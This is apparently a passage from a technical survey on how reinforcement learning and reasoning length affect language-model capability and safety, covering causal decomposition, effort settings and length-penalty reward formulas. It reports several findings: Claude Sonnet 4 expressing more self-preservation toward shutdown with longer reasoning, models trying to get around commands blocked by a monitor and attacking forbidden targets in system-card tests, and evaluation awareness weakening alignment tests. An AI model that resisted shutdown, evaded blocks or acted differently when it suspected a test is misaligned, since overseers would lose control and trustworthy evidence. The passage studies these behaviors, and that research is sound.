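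The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists four assumptions behind the standard formula for direct and indirect effects. Three of them essentially require that the cause and the mediator are both as good as random after accounting for observed background variables. Researchers can come close to this for the cause by giving the same questions to two versions of a model from one training run. The requirement is harder to meet for reasoning length, because it depends on the question and on the model's own earlier text. The fourth assumption is more technical, and a modified definition of the effects makes it unnecessary.

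*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) faced the same problem in studying how the organization of AI agents affects the safety of their work. The researchers randomly assigned the arrangements across 1,054 runs, so differences in the safety score between arrangements are causal. They also estimated how much of each difference came through the agents' testing for problems, discovering them and fixing them. These steps accounted for an estimated 57% to 149% of the effect of giving one agent responsibility for safety, depending on the group of runs. A share above 100% means that the rest of the effect went in the opposite direction. The shares are not causal, as the paper notes, because the researchers observed the testing, discovery and fixing but did not assign them. Reasoning length is also usually observed rather than assigned when two trained models are compared.

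The length-mix part is an effect of training, even when it is estimated perfectly. In the worked example, reinforcement learning raised the share of long responses from 50% to 80%, and the 1.8 points would not have appeared without that training. The division separates the ways training changed behavior, so it can suggest what would happen if a developer shortened the reasoning, but it can't show that length caused the harm and training did not.

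### How much of the gain in capability comes from length

The best-known attempt at this kind of division concerns test scores rather than safety. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Sonnet 3.6. He assumed that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Sonnet 3.6.

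Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores at several thinking budgets against the number of output tokens on a logarithmic scale, and they fell close to a straight line. He used the line to estimate what Sonnet 3.7 would score with as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6 used. The difference between that estimate and Sonnet 3.6's actual score is the gain at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning, up to about 30 times as many tokens.

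| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The straight line cannot continue forever, since scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Ord says an S-shaped curve would probably be more accurate near those limits, but that the gain at equal length would still be the smaller part of the total gain.

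The data came from the research group Epoch AI, which had reached a different answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributed roughly half of the improvement to training and half to longer reasoning. It counted the improvement from Sonnet 3.6 to Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking off as the effect of training. But even with extended thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6, so part of that improvement came from extra length. Ord's method corrects for this. The two analyses also use different units. Epoch AI converted scores into the extra pretraining compute that would have produced the same improvement, while Ord counted percentage points.

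Ord's percentages depend heavily on the order of the steps. He first switches to the new model at the old length and then lengthens the reasoning, the order that gave 3.5 and 2.7 points in the worked example. Any gain that requires both the training and the extra tokens therefore counts toward length. The reverse order would start by giving Sonnet 3.6 about 30 times as many tokens, and his data don't include that measurement. If the extra tokens didn't improve the older model's score, the length part on OTIS Mock AIME would fall from 45 points to zero and the same-length part would rise from 4 to 49.

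His order suits a question about costs because it shows how much of the improvement users must pay for each time they run the model. It does not show that the older model could have matched the newer one by thinking for longer. On the forum version of his later essay, *How well does RL scale?*, a reader made the related objection that training raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning productive, but replied that most of its benefit still comes through that longer reasoning, so the cost recurs with every use.

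Reinforcement learning may also not be the only difference between the two models. Epoch AI also assumed that it was, partly because Anthropic had described Sonnet 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ord argues that any other improvements would only strengthen his conclusion, because they would account for some of the gain at equal length. He is right about the gain at equal length, but other improvements could also have made the newer model better at using extra tokens, and his method would count that as a gain from length.

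### More training against more thinking

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) uses charts that OpenAI published for its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models to estimate what further reinforcement learning adds after the one-time move from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. In the o1 charts, using 100 times as much compute to answer raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for training is about half as steep, so Ord estimates that RL training needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from using 100 times as much to answer.

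The o1 training chart plots accuracy against training computation, but the model may have been reasoning for longer at each successive point, so the chart does not isolate the effect of training at equal length. Each training step also takes more computation as responses grow. In the forum discussion, Ord worked out that if length grew in proportion to the number of steps, as it roughly did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, total computation would grow with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times the computation would then allow only 10 times as many steps.

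Comparing o1 with o3 comes closer, because OpenAI plotted both models' scores against the tokens they used. OpenAI trained o3 with about 10 times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. On a test where using 100 times as many tokens adds 60 points, tripling the tokens adds about 14. The tenfold increase in RL compute would therefore add about 14 points at equal length, if nothing else had changed between the models.

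Other things may well have changed between o1 and o3. Epoch AI considers it very possible that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1, a newer model than the GPT-4o that probably underlies o1. If so, part of the saving in tokens would come from a better starting model. Ord also found a threefold saving between o3 and GPT-5, but this adds little support for his rule, because he did not know how much RL compute GPT-5 had used and inferred that a further tenfold increase would fit the pattern. He acknowledges that comparisons of public models include gains from sources other than reinforcement learning.

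Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the benefits of reinforcement learning come largely with longer chains of thought, but considers the evidence for the 10,000-to-100 ratio thin. The slopes come from only a few data points, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the original charts. Ord has a partial answer to the second complaint, since a later version of the o1 chart included relative figures that confirm the hundredfold range. A more serious objection is that the slope depends on the training method. In one study of RL scaling, an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable tests, although the study used far less computation than OpenAI used for o1 and o3.

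Later models have also needed far fewer tokens for the same result. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million in December. This is a large gain at equal length, but how much of it came from reinforcement learning cannot be determined from public data. Ord's results are therefore good evidence that early reasoning models owed much of their improvement to thinking for longer, but weak evidence for any general rate of substitution between training and thinking.

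### Four experimental designs

Two figures in the worked example describe models that nobody has observed. The 8.8% is the unsafe rate of the old policy with the new lengths, and the 10.5% is the rate of the new policy with the old lengths. Researchers can try to produce these conditions experimentally in four main ways.

Researchers can take one trained model and change how long it reasons, for instance with an effort setting. Making the old model reason for longer tests the 8.8% figure, and making the new one stop sooner tests the 10.5% figure. *BiasTrace* used this design to compare gpt-oss-120b at low and medium effort. As in that comparison, the control may change more than length. These experiments are inexpensive to run, and many researchers have run them.

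Researchers can train copies of a model for the same number of RL steps while varying how strongly the reward discourages long reasoning. *StartLux-Decision* (2026), which trained decision-making models with a penalty for reasoning beyond a chosen token budget, gives an idea of what this can reveal. A 512-token budget roughly halved reasoning length but reduced accuracy on pairs of test cases to 52.9%. With no length penalty, accuracy was 61.7%, but reasoning was 40% longer and about a third of the chains hit the 4,096-token limit before finishing.

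The effect also varied with how much reasoning a question had needed before training. In a model with 4 billion parameters, a 2,048-token budget raised accuracy by 2.5 points on questions that had previously taken fewer than 512 tokens, but lowered it by 5.9 points on those that had taken 2,048 to 4,095. An average over all the questions would partly hide both effects.

In this design, researchers assign the penalty but not the length. A penalty changes which responses the algorithm reinforces, so it may teach a model to skip checks or leave out explanations as well as to write less. The difference between the copies is a causal effect of the penalty, but attributing all of it to length requires assuming that the penalty affects behavior only through length.

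Researchers can also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at several points in one training run and compare them at matched lengths. This directly measures how much behavior changes when length stays the same. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) did this for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. It compared the model before reinforcement learning with three later checkpoints on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, running each at several effort settings.

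Beam's later checkpoints solved more problems than the starting model at comparable output lengths. They also kept improving at effort levels where the starting model had stopped benefiting from more tokens. At the highest reported effort level, the success rate was 35% after 79% of the run and 41% at the end. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve performance at equal length and also make extra length more useful. But Reflection AI added a harder set of software-engineering tasks 83% of the way through the run, so the last improvement may come partly from the new data and not only from more training. Checkpoints with the same average length may also divide their tokens differently among questions, so a stricter comparison would match lengths on each question.

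The most informative design is a full grid of RL compute and length pressure. Researchers train models under several levels of length pressure and test each one at several points in training. The smallest grid has four cells, filled in here with the figures from the worked example.

| | Length free to grow | Length held at its old distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Little RL | 7.0% unsafe | 7.0% unsafe |
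| Much RL | 13.2% unsafe | 10.5% unsafe, if the calculation is right |

The bottom-right cell tests the calculation. If that model gave unsafe answers 12% of the time, letting length grow would have added only 1.2 points, not 2.7. The likely explanations would be that difficult requests had exaggerated the effect of length, or that the penalty had changed something besides length. Testing the same checkpoints at several effort settings would help distinguish between these explanations.

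Length pressure has had little time to act early in training, so the top row of the grid provides almost no information about a lightly trained model that reasons for a long time. Researchers would have to lengthen that model's reasoning by other means. They would also have to choose whether to match models by training steps or by RL compute, because longer rollouts use more compute per step. Each level of length pressure needs its own training run, and preferably several with different random seeds. Four levels with three seeds each would take 12 runs, and checkpoints saved along the way would supply the different amounts of training without further runs. Beam's comparison covers part of such a grid, but it varied effort at test time instead of training separate copies under different length penalties.

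## Changing the length while the weights stay the same

The easiest way to test whether reasoning length affects a behavior is to make one trained model reason for longer and see whether the behavior changes. But whatever makes the reasoning longer may also change the behavior in other ways.

### How researchers vary the length

A token budget is the number of reasoning tokens that a user allows a model. Software may enforce it by cutting the reasoning off, or the prompt may state it as a request. The model can stop early, so a bigger budget does not guarantee longer reasoning. Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, asked models to explain the jokes in about 300 captioned cartoons. Qwen Plus rarely used more than 400 reasoning tokens, even with a budget of 2,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 83.6% with its smallest budget, 1,024 tokens, and clearly worse with larger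 ones. This is odd, because most of its responses used only hundreds of tokens, well below the limit. A minority of much longer responses could account for the drop, or the budget may have changed how the model reasoned as well as how long it could reason. That second possibility is a bigger concern with effort settings, because training may have attached other habits to them.

Researchers can also switch reasoning off. Some Claude models have an option for this, and with open-weight models, researchers insert an empty pair of reasoning tags so that the model goes straight to its answer. OpenAI's o-series models offered no way to switch reasoning off. But a response with no reasoning tokens can still contain reasoning. For one condition in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) turned off Claude Opus 4's thinking mode and told the model to answer directly.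 In one published example, it still listed the relevant facts and worked out the solution in its visible answer.

Natural variation requires no control at all. Researchers sample several responses to the same question under the same settings and sort them by length.

### A counting problem with distractions

Gema and colleagues used both approaches on the same tests, which makes their study unusually useful for distinguishing the effects of each. They looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes answers worse. In the simplest task, the prompt mentions two objects, adds irrelevant statements and asks how many objects there are. One question begins "You have a board game and a video game", mentions a 13% probability that the games are imported and a 61% probability about who gave them, and asks for the number of games. The correct answer is always 2. The researchers wrote 2,500 such questions,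 each with one to five irrelevant statements.

In the setup the researchers call controlled overthinking, they used the system prompt to state a token budget of up to 16,384, add a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and tell the model that it must use all of its thinking tokens. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in effort levels instead. Actual length rose only modestly with the requested budget, so they plotted accuracy against the average number of tokens the models used.

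In the natural overthinking setup, the researchers requested step-by-step analysis without mentioning a budget. They sampled five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. They then compared accuracy across all the shortest responses, all the second-shortest, and so on. Each rank includes exactly one response to every question, so differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain differences in accuracy between ranks.

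Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but in both setups its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped from 70% for its shortest responses to 30% for its longest in the natural setup, but showed no clear trend in the controlled setup. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect when the researchers raised its effort and declined slightly in the natural setup. It also wrote less than the other two models, so it had less opportunity to make mistakes.

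The reasoning on the board-game question suggests how extra length can do harm. Claude Opus 4 found the answer 2 more than once, but kept going because the percentages seemed too precise to be irrelevant. It finally multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26. An order to use every token gives a model a reason to continue after it has solved the problem, so the decline in accuracy might come from the order and have little to do with length in general. The researchers tested this with a third prompt, which stated a budget but said the model need not use it all. Claude models still became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, so the order cannot be the whole explanation.

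The harm depends heavily on the task. On four sets of ordinary arithmetic problems, longer reasoning made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 or o4-mini, even though one of the sets contained irrelevant information. Distractors about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered accuracy on the counting questions by at most about 2 percentage points. In another test, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study hours, which had a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades, and more on sleep and stress. When the prompt included 8 or 16 students with known grades, the decline in performance disappeared for almost every model. Longer reasoning seems to hurt mainly when a prompt contains plausible but misleading information and nothing to check it against.

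On a set of 200 logic puzzles, the two setups gave opposite results. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, became more accurate when the researchers induced longer reasoning. But in the natural setup, longer responses were less accurate for all nine models in the study. In the shortest responses, the models usually worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they tried one arrangement after another and questioned deductions they had already made. An early false deduction may therefore have caused the extra length, in which case letting the same model reason for longer could still help.

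The wording of a budget can reverse the effect of longer reasoning on accuracy. On these puzzles, o3-mini became more accurate with longer reasoning when the prompt required it to use its full budget, and less accurate when the prompt made this optional.

### Self-preservation in Claude Sonnet 4

The study's most widely discussed result concerns safety. The researchers gave the models 15 existing sets of questions about behavior that could matter in advanced AI, such as seeking power or accepting changes to their goals. One set has 953 questions about being shut down. In a typical question, developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the current one, and they ask how it feels about this. The model chooses between "I am okay with that" and "I am not okay with that". The score is the share of answers that show no wish to survive.

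In the controlled setup, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. The score rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at 71–72% for DeepSeek-R1. Scores also rose for o3-mini and two open models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. Longer reasoning therefore does not push models in general toward self-preservation.

Claude Sonnet 4's explanations changed along with its choices. With thinking off, it tended to dismiss the question by denying any sense of self-preservation. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it acknowledged a preference for continuing to operate but discussed it in practical terms, such as whether the system was still useful. With 16,384 tokens, it examined its supposed feelings at length, used more emotional language, and often asked whether the preference was real or only simulated.

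A drop of 13 points over 953 questions, each asked three times at every budget, is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers set the budget themselves, so something they changed caused the drop, but it may not have been the length alone. The lowest setting turned off thinking and used a different system prompt, so some of the drop may come from switching between two modes. At the higher settings, the prompt told the model to fill its budget while thinking about its own shutdown. Introspection is an obvious way to fill thousands of tokens on that subject, but a model reasoning at length for another purpose might never introspect.

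The result is also not typical of the study, which tested nine models on fifteen sets of questions. Most of the 135 combinations showed flat or noisy trends, and the researchers concentrated on the shutdown questions because the pattern there was clear. A model's choice between two sentences is weak evidence about what it would do to avoid being shut down.

The result still matters for comparisons between training stages. If a model expressed more self-preservation after reinforcement learning had lengthened its reasoning, the extra length would be a plausible cause in a model like Claude Sonnet 4 but an unlikely one in a model like o3. To find out, the developer would have to vary the length of that model's reasoning.

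### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model could score 47% by accepting shutdown every time on 47% of the questions and objecting every time on the rest, which would look like a settled view. It could also score 47% by changing its answer to the same question from one attempt to the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) published 30 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 gave to one question about being disconnected. The model switched between the two options on almost every attempt. They picked the example because it was one of the most variable in the set, but their study as a whole measures how much of a model's error comes from this kind of inconsistency.

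They divide error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total that comes from scatter:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error,

where both sums run over all the questions. At 0, the model makes the same mistakes every time. At 1, all of its errors are inconsistent.

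For a question with two options, we can score a wrong answer as 1 and a correct one as 0. If the model is wrong a fraction p of the time, its error is p, of which p² is bias² and p(1 − p) is variance. Suppose a model answers ten questions and is wrong 30% of the time overall. If it always gets the same three questions wrong and the other seven right, the variance is zero and so is the error-incoherence. If it instead gets each question wrong 30% of the time, the total error is still 3, but the variance is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2.1 and the error-incoherence is 2.1 / 3 = 0.7.

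Error-incoherence describes the pattern of errors, not their number. A model that answers each question unsafely 1% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.99, although it is much safer than one that always fails the same 30% of questions. Error-incoherence can therefore rise even as safety improves.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of this calculation based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. It suits their test because they asked the leading models to give a probability for each option. A version based on squared differences, like the example above, gave similar results.

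They first sorted questions by the models' average reasoning length. Error-incoherence rose with length on science questions, software-engineering tasks and questions about AI risk. As with accuracy, this comparison mixes length with question difficulty, so they also split all the responses to each question from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, at that question's median length. For the software tasks, they split attempts at the median number of actions. The longer halves had about the same average accuracy as the shorter ones but substantially higher error-incoherence.

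Larger reasoning budgets made models more accurate on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model tested except Claude Sonnet 4. By contrast, models were much more inconsistent when their reasoning was longer by chance.

The ten questions show how these results could both be true. Suppose that some attempts go smoothly and others get stuck. On a smooth attempt, the model gives its usual answer, which is right on seven questions and wrong on three. On a stuck attempt, it writes for longer and more or less guesses, with a 70% chance of being right on any question. Both kinds of attempt are 70% accurate, but error-incoherence is 0 among the smooth ones and 0.7 among the stuck ones. Splitting responses at the median length would put most of the stuck attempts in the longer half, so error-incoherence would be much higher there even though length did not cause the difference.

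A larger budget lengthens both smooth and stuck attempts, so it does not separate them. If the extra tokens have no effect, error-incoherence does not change. If they help some stuck attempts reach the right answer, error-incoherence can fall while accuracy rises. Most of the models showed this pattern.

Hägele and colleagues also think larger budgets probably help by improving backtracking and error correction. They tested one form of error correction directly by averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. Checking within a single chain of thought might have a similar effect, but there is little evidence for this. The frequency of "wait" in the Qwen3 models' reasoning had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA and a positive relation on a test of general knowledge. Developers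 also do not publish how their reasoning budgets work, so the budget may do something other than add room for checking.

The natural variation on GPQA also came partly from differences in the prompt, not only from random sampling. The 30 responses to each question came from ten versions of the prompt with different worked examples, sampled three times each. Some examples may have made the model both write more and answer less consistently. This is unlikely to be the main reason longer responses were more incoherent, because the same pattern appeared on the software tasks, which did not vary the prompt in this way.

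The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on long tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their data support this prediction for tasks that naturally take long reasoning. They do not show that making a model reason for longer makes it more erratic, and the budget experiments mostly suggest the opposite. So if reinforcement learning lengthens a model's reasoning and its errors become less consistent, the added length is not the obvious cause.

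### What a change in length can prove

The table sets the two kinds of comparison side by side for cases in which researchers tried both.

| Model and test | Longer because of a prompt or setting | Longer by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, counting with mathematical distractors (Gema and colleagues) | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| DeepSeek-R1, same test with five distractors (Gema and colleagues) | No clear trend | Accuracy falls from 70% to 30% |
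| o3-mini, logic puzzles (Gema and colleagues) | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |
| o3-mini and o4-mini, GPQA (Hägele and colleagues) | Error-incoherence falls slightly | Error-incoherence rises sharply |

Sorting repeated responses to the same question by length shows whether length predicts a behavior. If unusually long responses are less reliable, a developer monitoring the model can flag them for review without knowing the cause. But a response may be long because it has already gone wrong, so the developer cannot infer from this comparison what would happen if every response were shorter.

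Changing a budget or effort setting reveals the causal effect of the setting as a whole, because the researcher decides which responses get which setting. To estimate the effect of length, we can divide the change in behavior by the change in length. If higher effort adds 2,000 tokens and lowers the rate of unsafe answers by 4 percentage points, the estimate is a reduction of 2 points per 1,000 tokens. Statisticians call a variable used in this way an instrument. The method is valid only if the setting affects behavior through length alone. If 3 of the 4 points came from a more cautious style that the model had learned to associate with the word "high", the effect of length would be a reduction of 0.5 points per 1,000 tokens.

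The mistake is larger when the setting barely changes the length. If higher effort added only 200 tokens, those 3 points alone would look like an effect of 15 points per 1,000 tokens. This matters in practice because requested budgets often change actual length only a little.

The case that longer reasoning itself hurts performance is stronger when both approaches agree. On the counting questions, Claude Opus 4 did worse with longer reasoning whether the prompt asked for it or the length varied by chance. The wording of a budget could bias only the first result, and early mistakes that lengthen the reasoning could bias only the second. Two separate biases could still produce the same trend, but a single effect of length is a simpler explanation. DeepSeek-R1's performance dropped sharply only in the natural setup, which is better evidence that confusion lengthens its reasoning than that longer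 reasoning confuses it.

Neither approach fully reproduces what happens in training. The tokens that a model adds on request may be repetition, second-guessing or attempts to use an irrelevant percentage. Reinforcement learning tends to add whatever earned reward, such as a check that catches errors. Researchers who prompt an early checkpoint to reason longer can therefore underestimate what learned length contributes, or attribute harm to length when it comes from padding.

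### Effort levels in developers' own tests

Developers publish most major models with a system card, a document that describes the model's capabilities and safety tests. System cards contain far more alignment results than academic studies do, but their main results often come from a single effort level. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety evaluations, such as those for disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because those settings account for most usage. It measures capabilities at maximum effort to find their upper bound.

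The headline figures for tests of whether a model breaks rules or deceives users during a task come from the other end of the range, maximum effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at that setting. In one test, after a second model blocked a command as unsafe, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error, the rates were 64% and 19%. In a set of very difficult hacking exercises with a planted opportunity to cheat, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

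Such large differences are good evidence that GPT-6 Astra behaves better in these tests at that setting. They don't show how much is due to training and how much to reasoning length, since two models at maximum effort may write very different amounts. OpenAI acknowledges this problem when comparing GPT-6 Astra's training checkpoints. It gave them all the same effort setting but notes that reasoning length may have changed during training.

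One result in the card does vary effort on a single model. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra in six environments designed to reveal deception and sabotage. In 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort level, "xhigh", the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. At maximum effort, it did so in 50.6%.

A longer chain of thought has more room for such a remark, so the increase may partly reflect suspicions that the model would have acted on without stating at lower effort. The extra reasoning could also have helped it notice signs of a test. This distinction matters for interpreting the other results, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Given this awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against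 the model's alignment. Raising the effort may therefore make an alignment test both more demanding and less informative.

Results from one effort level are also a poor guide to the others. GPT-6 Astra made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged as inaccurate, and OpenAI reports that the improvement was particularly large at very low reasoning settings. The highest setting doesn't always give the best performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, at high effort rather than maximum. For alignment, the worst setting may depend on the model. Judging by the shutdown questions, it would be the longest reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4 and the shortest for o3.

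Developers already compare some capabilities at similar token counts. On ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Sol, a less capable relative of GPT-6 Astra, succeeded more often than GPT-5.6 Sol when both used similar numbers of output tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum, 30.3% against 22.1%, but used many more tokens to do so. The same card compares models' control over their chains of thought at matched lengths, because longer chains are harder to control. Plotting how often models try to get around a blocked command at each token count would show how much of GPT-6 Astra's advantage remains when its reasoning is no longer than its predecessor's.

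## Length penalties

A length penalty lowers the reward for long responses during reinforcement learning. It acts earlier than an effort setting, which changes how long a finished model reasons. Developers mostly use penalties to make models cheaper to run, but researchers can also use them to vary reasoning length while keeping the number of training steps the same.

### A penalty for long correct answers

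Most length penalties apply only to correct answers, because penalizing wrong answers too would teach the model to give up sooner on questions it can't solve. If every token reduced the reward a little, a short wrong answer would get more reward than a long one.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use the formula

reward = correct × (1 − α × sigmoid(z)), with z = (L − mean) / SD.

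Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the number of tokens in the response. The mean and standard deviation (SD) come from the correct rollouts for the same question, so z is how many standard deviations longer or shorter a response is than the average correct one. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns z into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a response of average length. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty.

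Suppose that α is 0.4 and that correct answers to a question average 3,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,000. A correct answer of 2,000 tokens has z = −1 and a sigmoid of 0.269, so its reward is 1 − 0.4 × 0.269 = 0.892. A correct answer of 4,000 tokens has a sigmoid of 0.731 and a reward of 0.708. Even an extremely long correct answer gets at least 0.6, and a wrong answer gets 0 at any length, so any correct answer scores higher than any wrong one. The formula compares responses to the same question, so it doesn't penalize answers to a hard question for needing more tokens than answers to an easy one.

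Arora and Zanette took two models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, and trained them for 100 steps on about 3,200 mathematics problems. With α = 0.1, the larger model's average response on MATH problems fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1%. Accuracy dropped more with α = 0.4, and the researchers suspect that the responses shortened too quickly for the model to adapt.

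They also trained with α = 0, which is ordinary outcome-based training, and responses to the MATH and AIME problems became shorter even then. Comparing the penalized model with the original model would therefore overstate the penalty's effect. Compared with the α = 0 run, the α = 0.2 run used 22% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 and 77% fewer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

In a later version of the paper, Arora and Zanette prove that a model able to learn any distribution of responses would maximize this kind of reward by giving the shortest correct response to every question. For "What is 17 × 24?", that would be "408" with no working. Real models keep reasoning because they need it to get the answer right. But they get no reward for anything else the reasoning might contain, such as an explanation a human could check or an admission of what influenced the answer.

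Some penalties do apply to wrong answers. The reward for Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, adds as much as 0.5 for the shortest responses to a question and subtracts as much as 0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer can't earn the bonus but can still lose reward for being long. *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization* (2025) reports that this reward, applied early in training, drastically shortened responses, disrupted the model's exploration of different approaches and worsened its performance.

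### Linear penalties and token caps

A linear penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward for each token. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version in which a correct answer of L tokens earns 1 − γL and a wrong one earns 0. With γ = 0.0001, a correct answer earns 0.8 at 2,000 tokens and 0.2 at 8,000. At 12,000 tokens it earns −0.2, which is less than a wrong answer. γ therefore has to be small enough to suit the hardest questions, and it may then be too small to matter on easy ones.

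In one set of experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 85.1% on GSM8K and averaged 1,921 tokens after training without a length penalty. With a linear length penalty, it scored 76.1% and averaged 421 tokens. On AIME 2025, accuracy was 25.0% without the penalty and 23.3% with it. The two runs also used different algorithms, so the penalty may not account for all of the differences.

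Developers can also set a hard cap on response length during training and treat any response that reaches it as wrong. A softer version, used in the runs that compared GRPO, GSPO and LUSPO, subtracts reward only as a response approaches the cap.

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares hard caps with other penalties. The paper's own method, LASER, adds a bonus of 0.5 to a correct answer that stays within a target length. Longer correct answers get no bonus but still earn the full reward for being correct. The table shows results for the same starting model, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems.

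| Training | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.9% | 28.9% | 10,177 |
| Hard cap at 8,192 tokens | 55.3% | 24.8% | 2,915 |
| Hard cap at 4,096 tokens | 49.4% | 19.2% | 1,646 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty, α = 0.2 | 54.7% | 28.1% | 3,085 |
| LASER, target 4,096 tokens | 58.7% | 31.0% | 3,636 |
| LASER, target 8,192 tokens | 60.2% | 31.5% | 4,509 |

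The hard caps hurt performance most on AIME, the most difficult of the four sets. The starting model used more than 8,192 tokens on over 75% of its attempts at AIME problems, but on only 15% of its attempts at MATH-500. A cap therefore gave many attempts that might have succeeded the same reward as failures. *ExpThink* (2026) reports a similar result for a penalty that gave long correct answers zero reward. The model learned to write very short outputs, and its accuracy fell.

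The table has no row for training without a length penalty, so LASER's gain of 3.3 points over the starting model may come from reinforcement learning in general. Training without the penalty might even have raised accuracy more by allowing longer responses.

### A coefficient that adjusts itself

Penalty strengths are hard to choose in advance, because a penalty that suits a long-winded model may be too strong once its responses have shortened. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, let the software adjust the coefficient during training. A correct answer starts at +1 and a wrong one at −1, and the software then subtracts

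λ × max(0, L / target − 1).

With a target of 4,000 tokens and λ = 0.1, a correct response of 12,000 tokens exceeds the target by 200% and loses 0.2 from its reward. The penalty doesn't change the reward for responses below the target, so the model has no direct incentive to go shorter than that. The software keeps the reward between −1 and 1. Wrong answers already receive −1, so in practice this penalty also affects only correct ones.

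After each step, the software changes λ in proportion to how far the average response is from the target. With a target of 4,000 tokens, responses that average 9,000 are 125% over, so a step size of 0.005 raises λ by about 0.006. λ falls when the average is below the target. In the run with the 4,000-token target, λ peaked around step 150 and was close to zero by about step 450, but the responses did not get longer again. By the end of training they averaged about 2,000 tokens on the training questions, half the target, with almost no penalty left. A developer who looked only at the final value of λ would badly underestimate how much the penalty had shaped the model.

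On AIME 2024 and 2025, the average response of this 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 16,900 tokens to 6,200. Its accuracy across four mathematics competitions was 33.9%, up from 33.1% before training. A run with λ fixed at 0.1 produced longer responses and 31.5% accuracy. The advantage over a fixed λ nearly disappeared in a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with a target of 8,000 tokens. With either kind of coefficient, its responses became about 38% shorter and its accuracy fell from 75.5% to about 70%. Li and colleagues also did not train a model without a penalty, so the size of the penalty's own effect is unknown.

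### Rewards that stabilize growth

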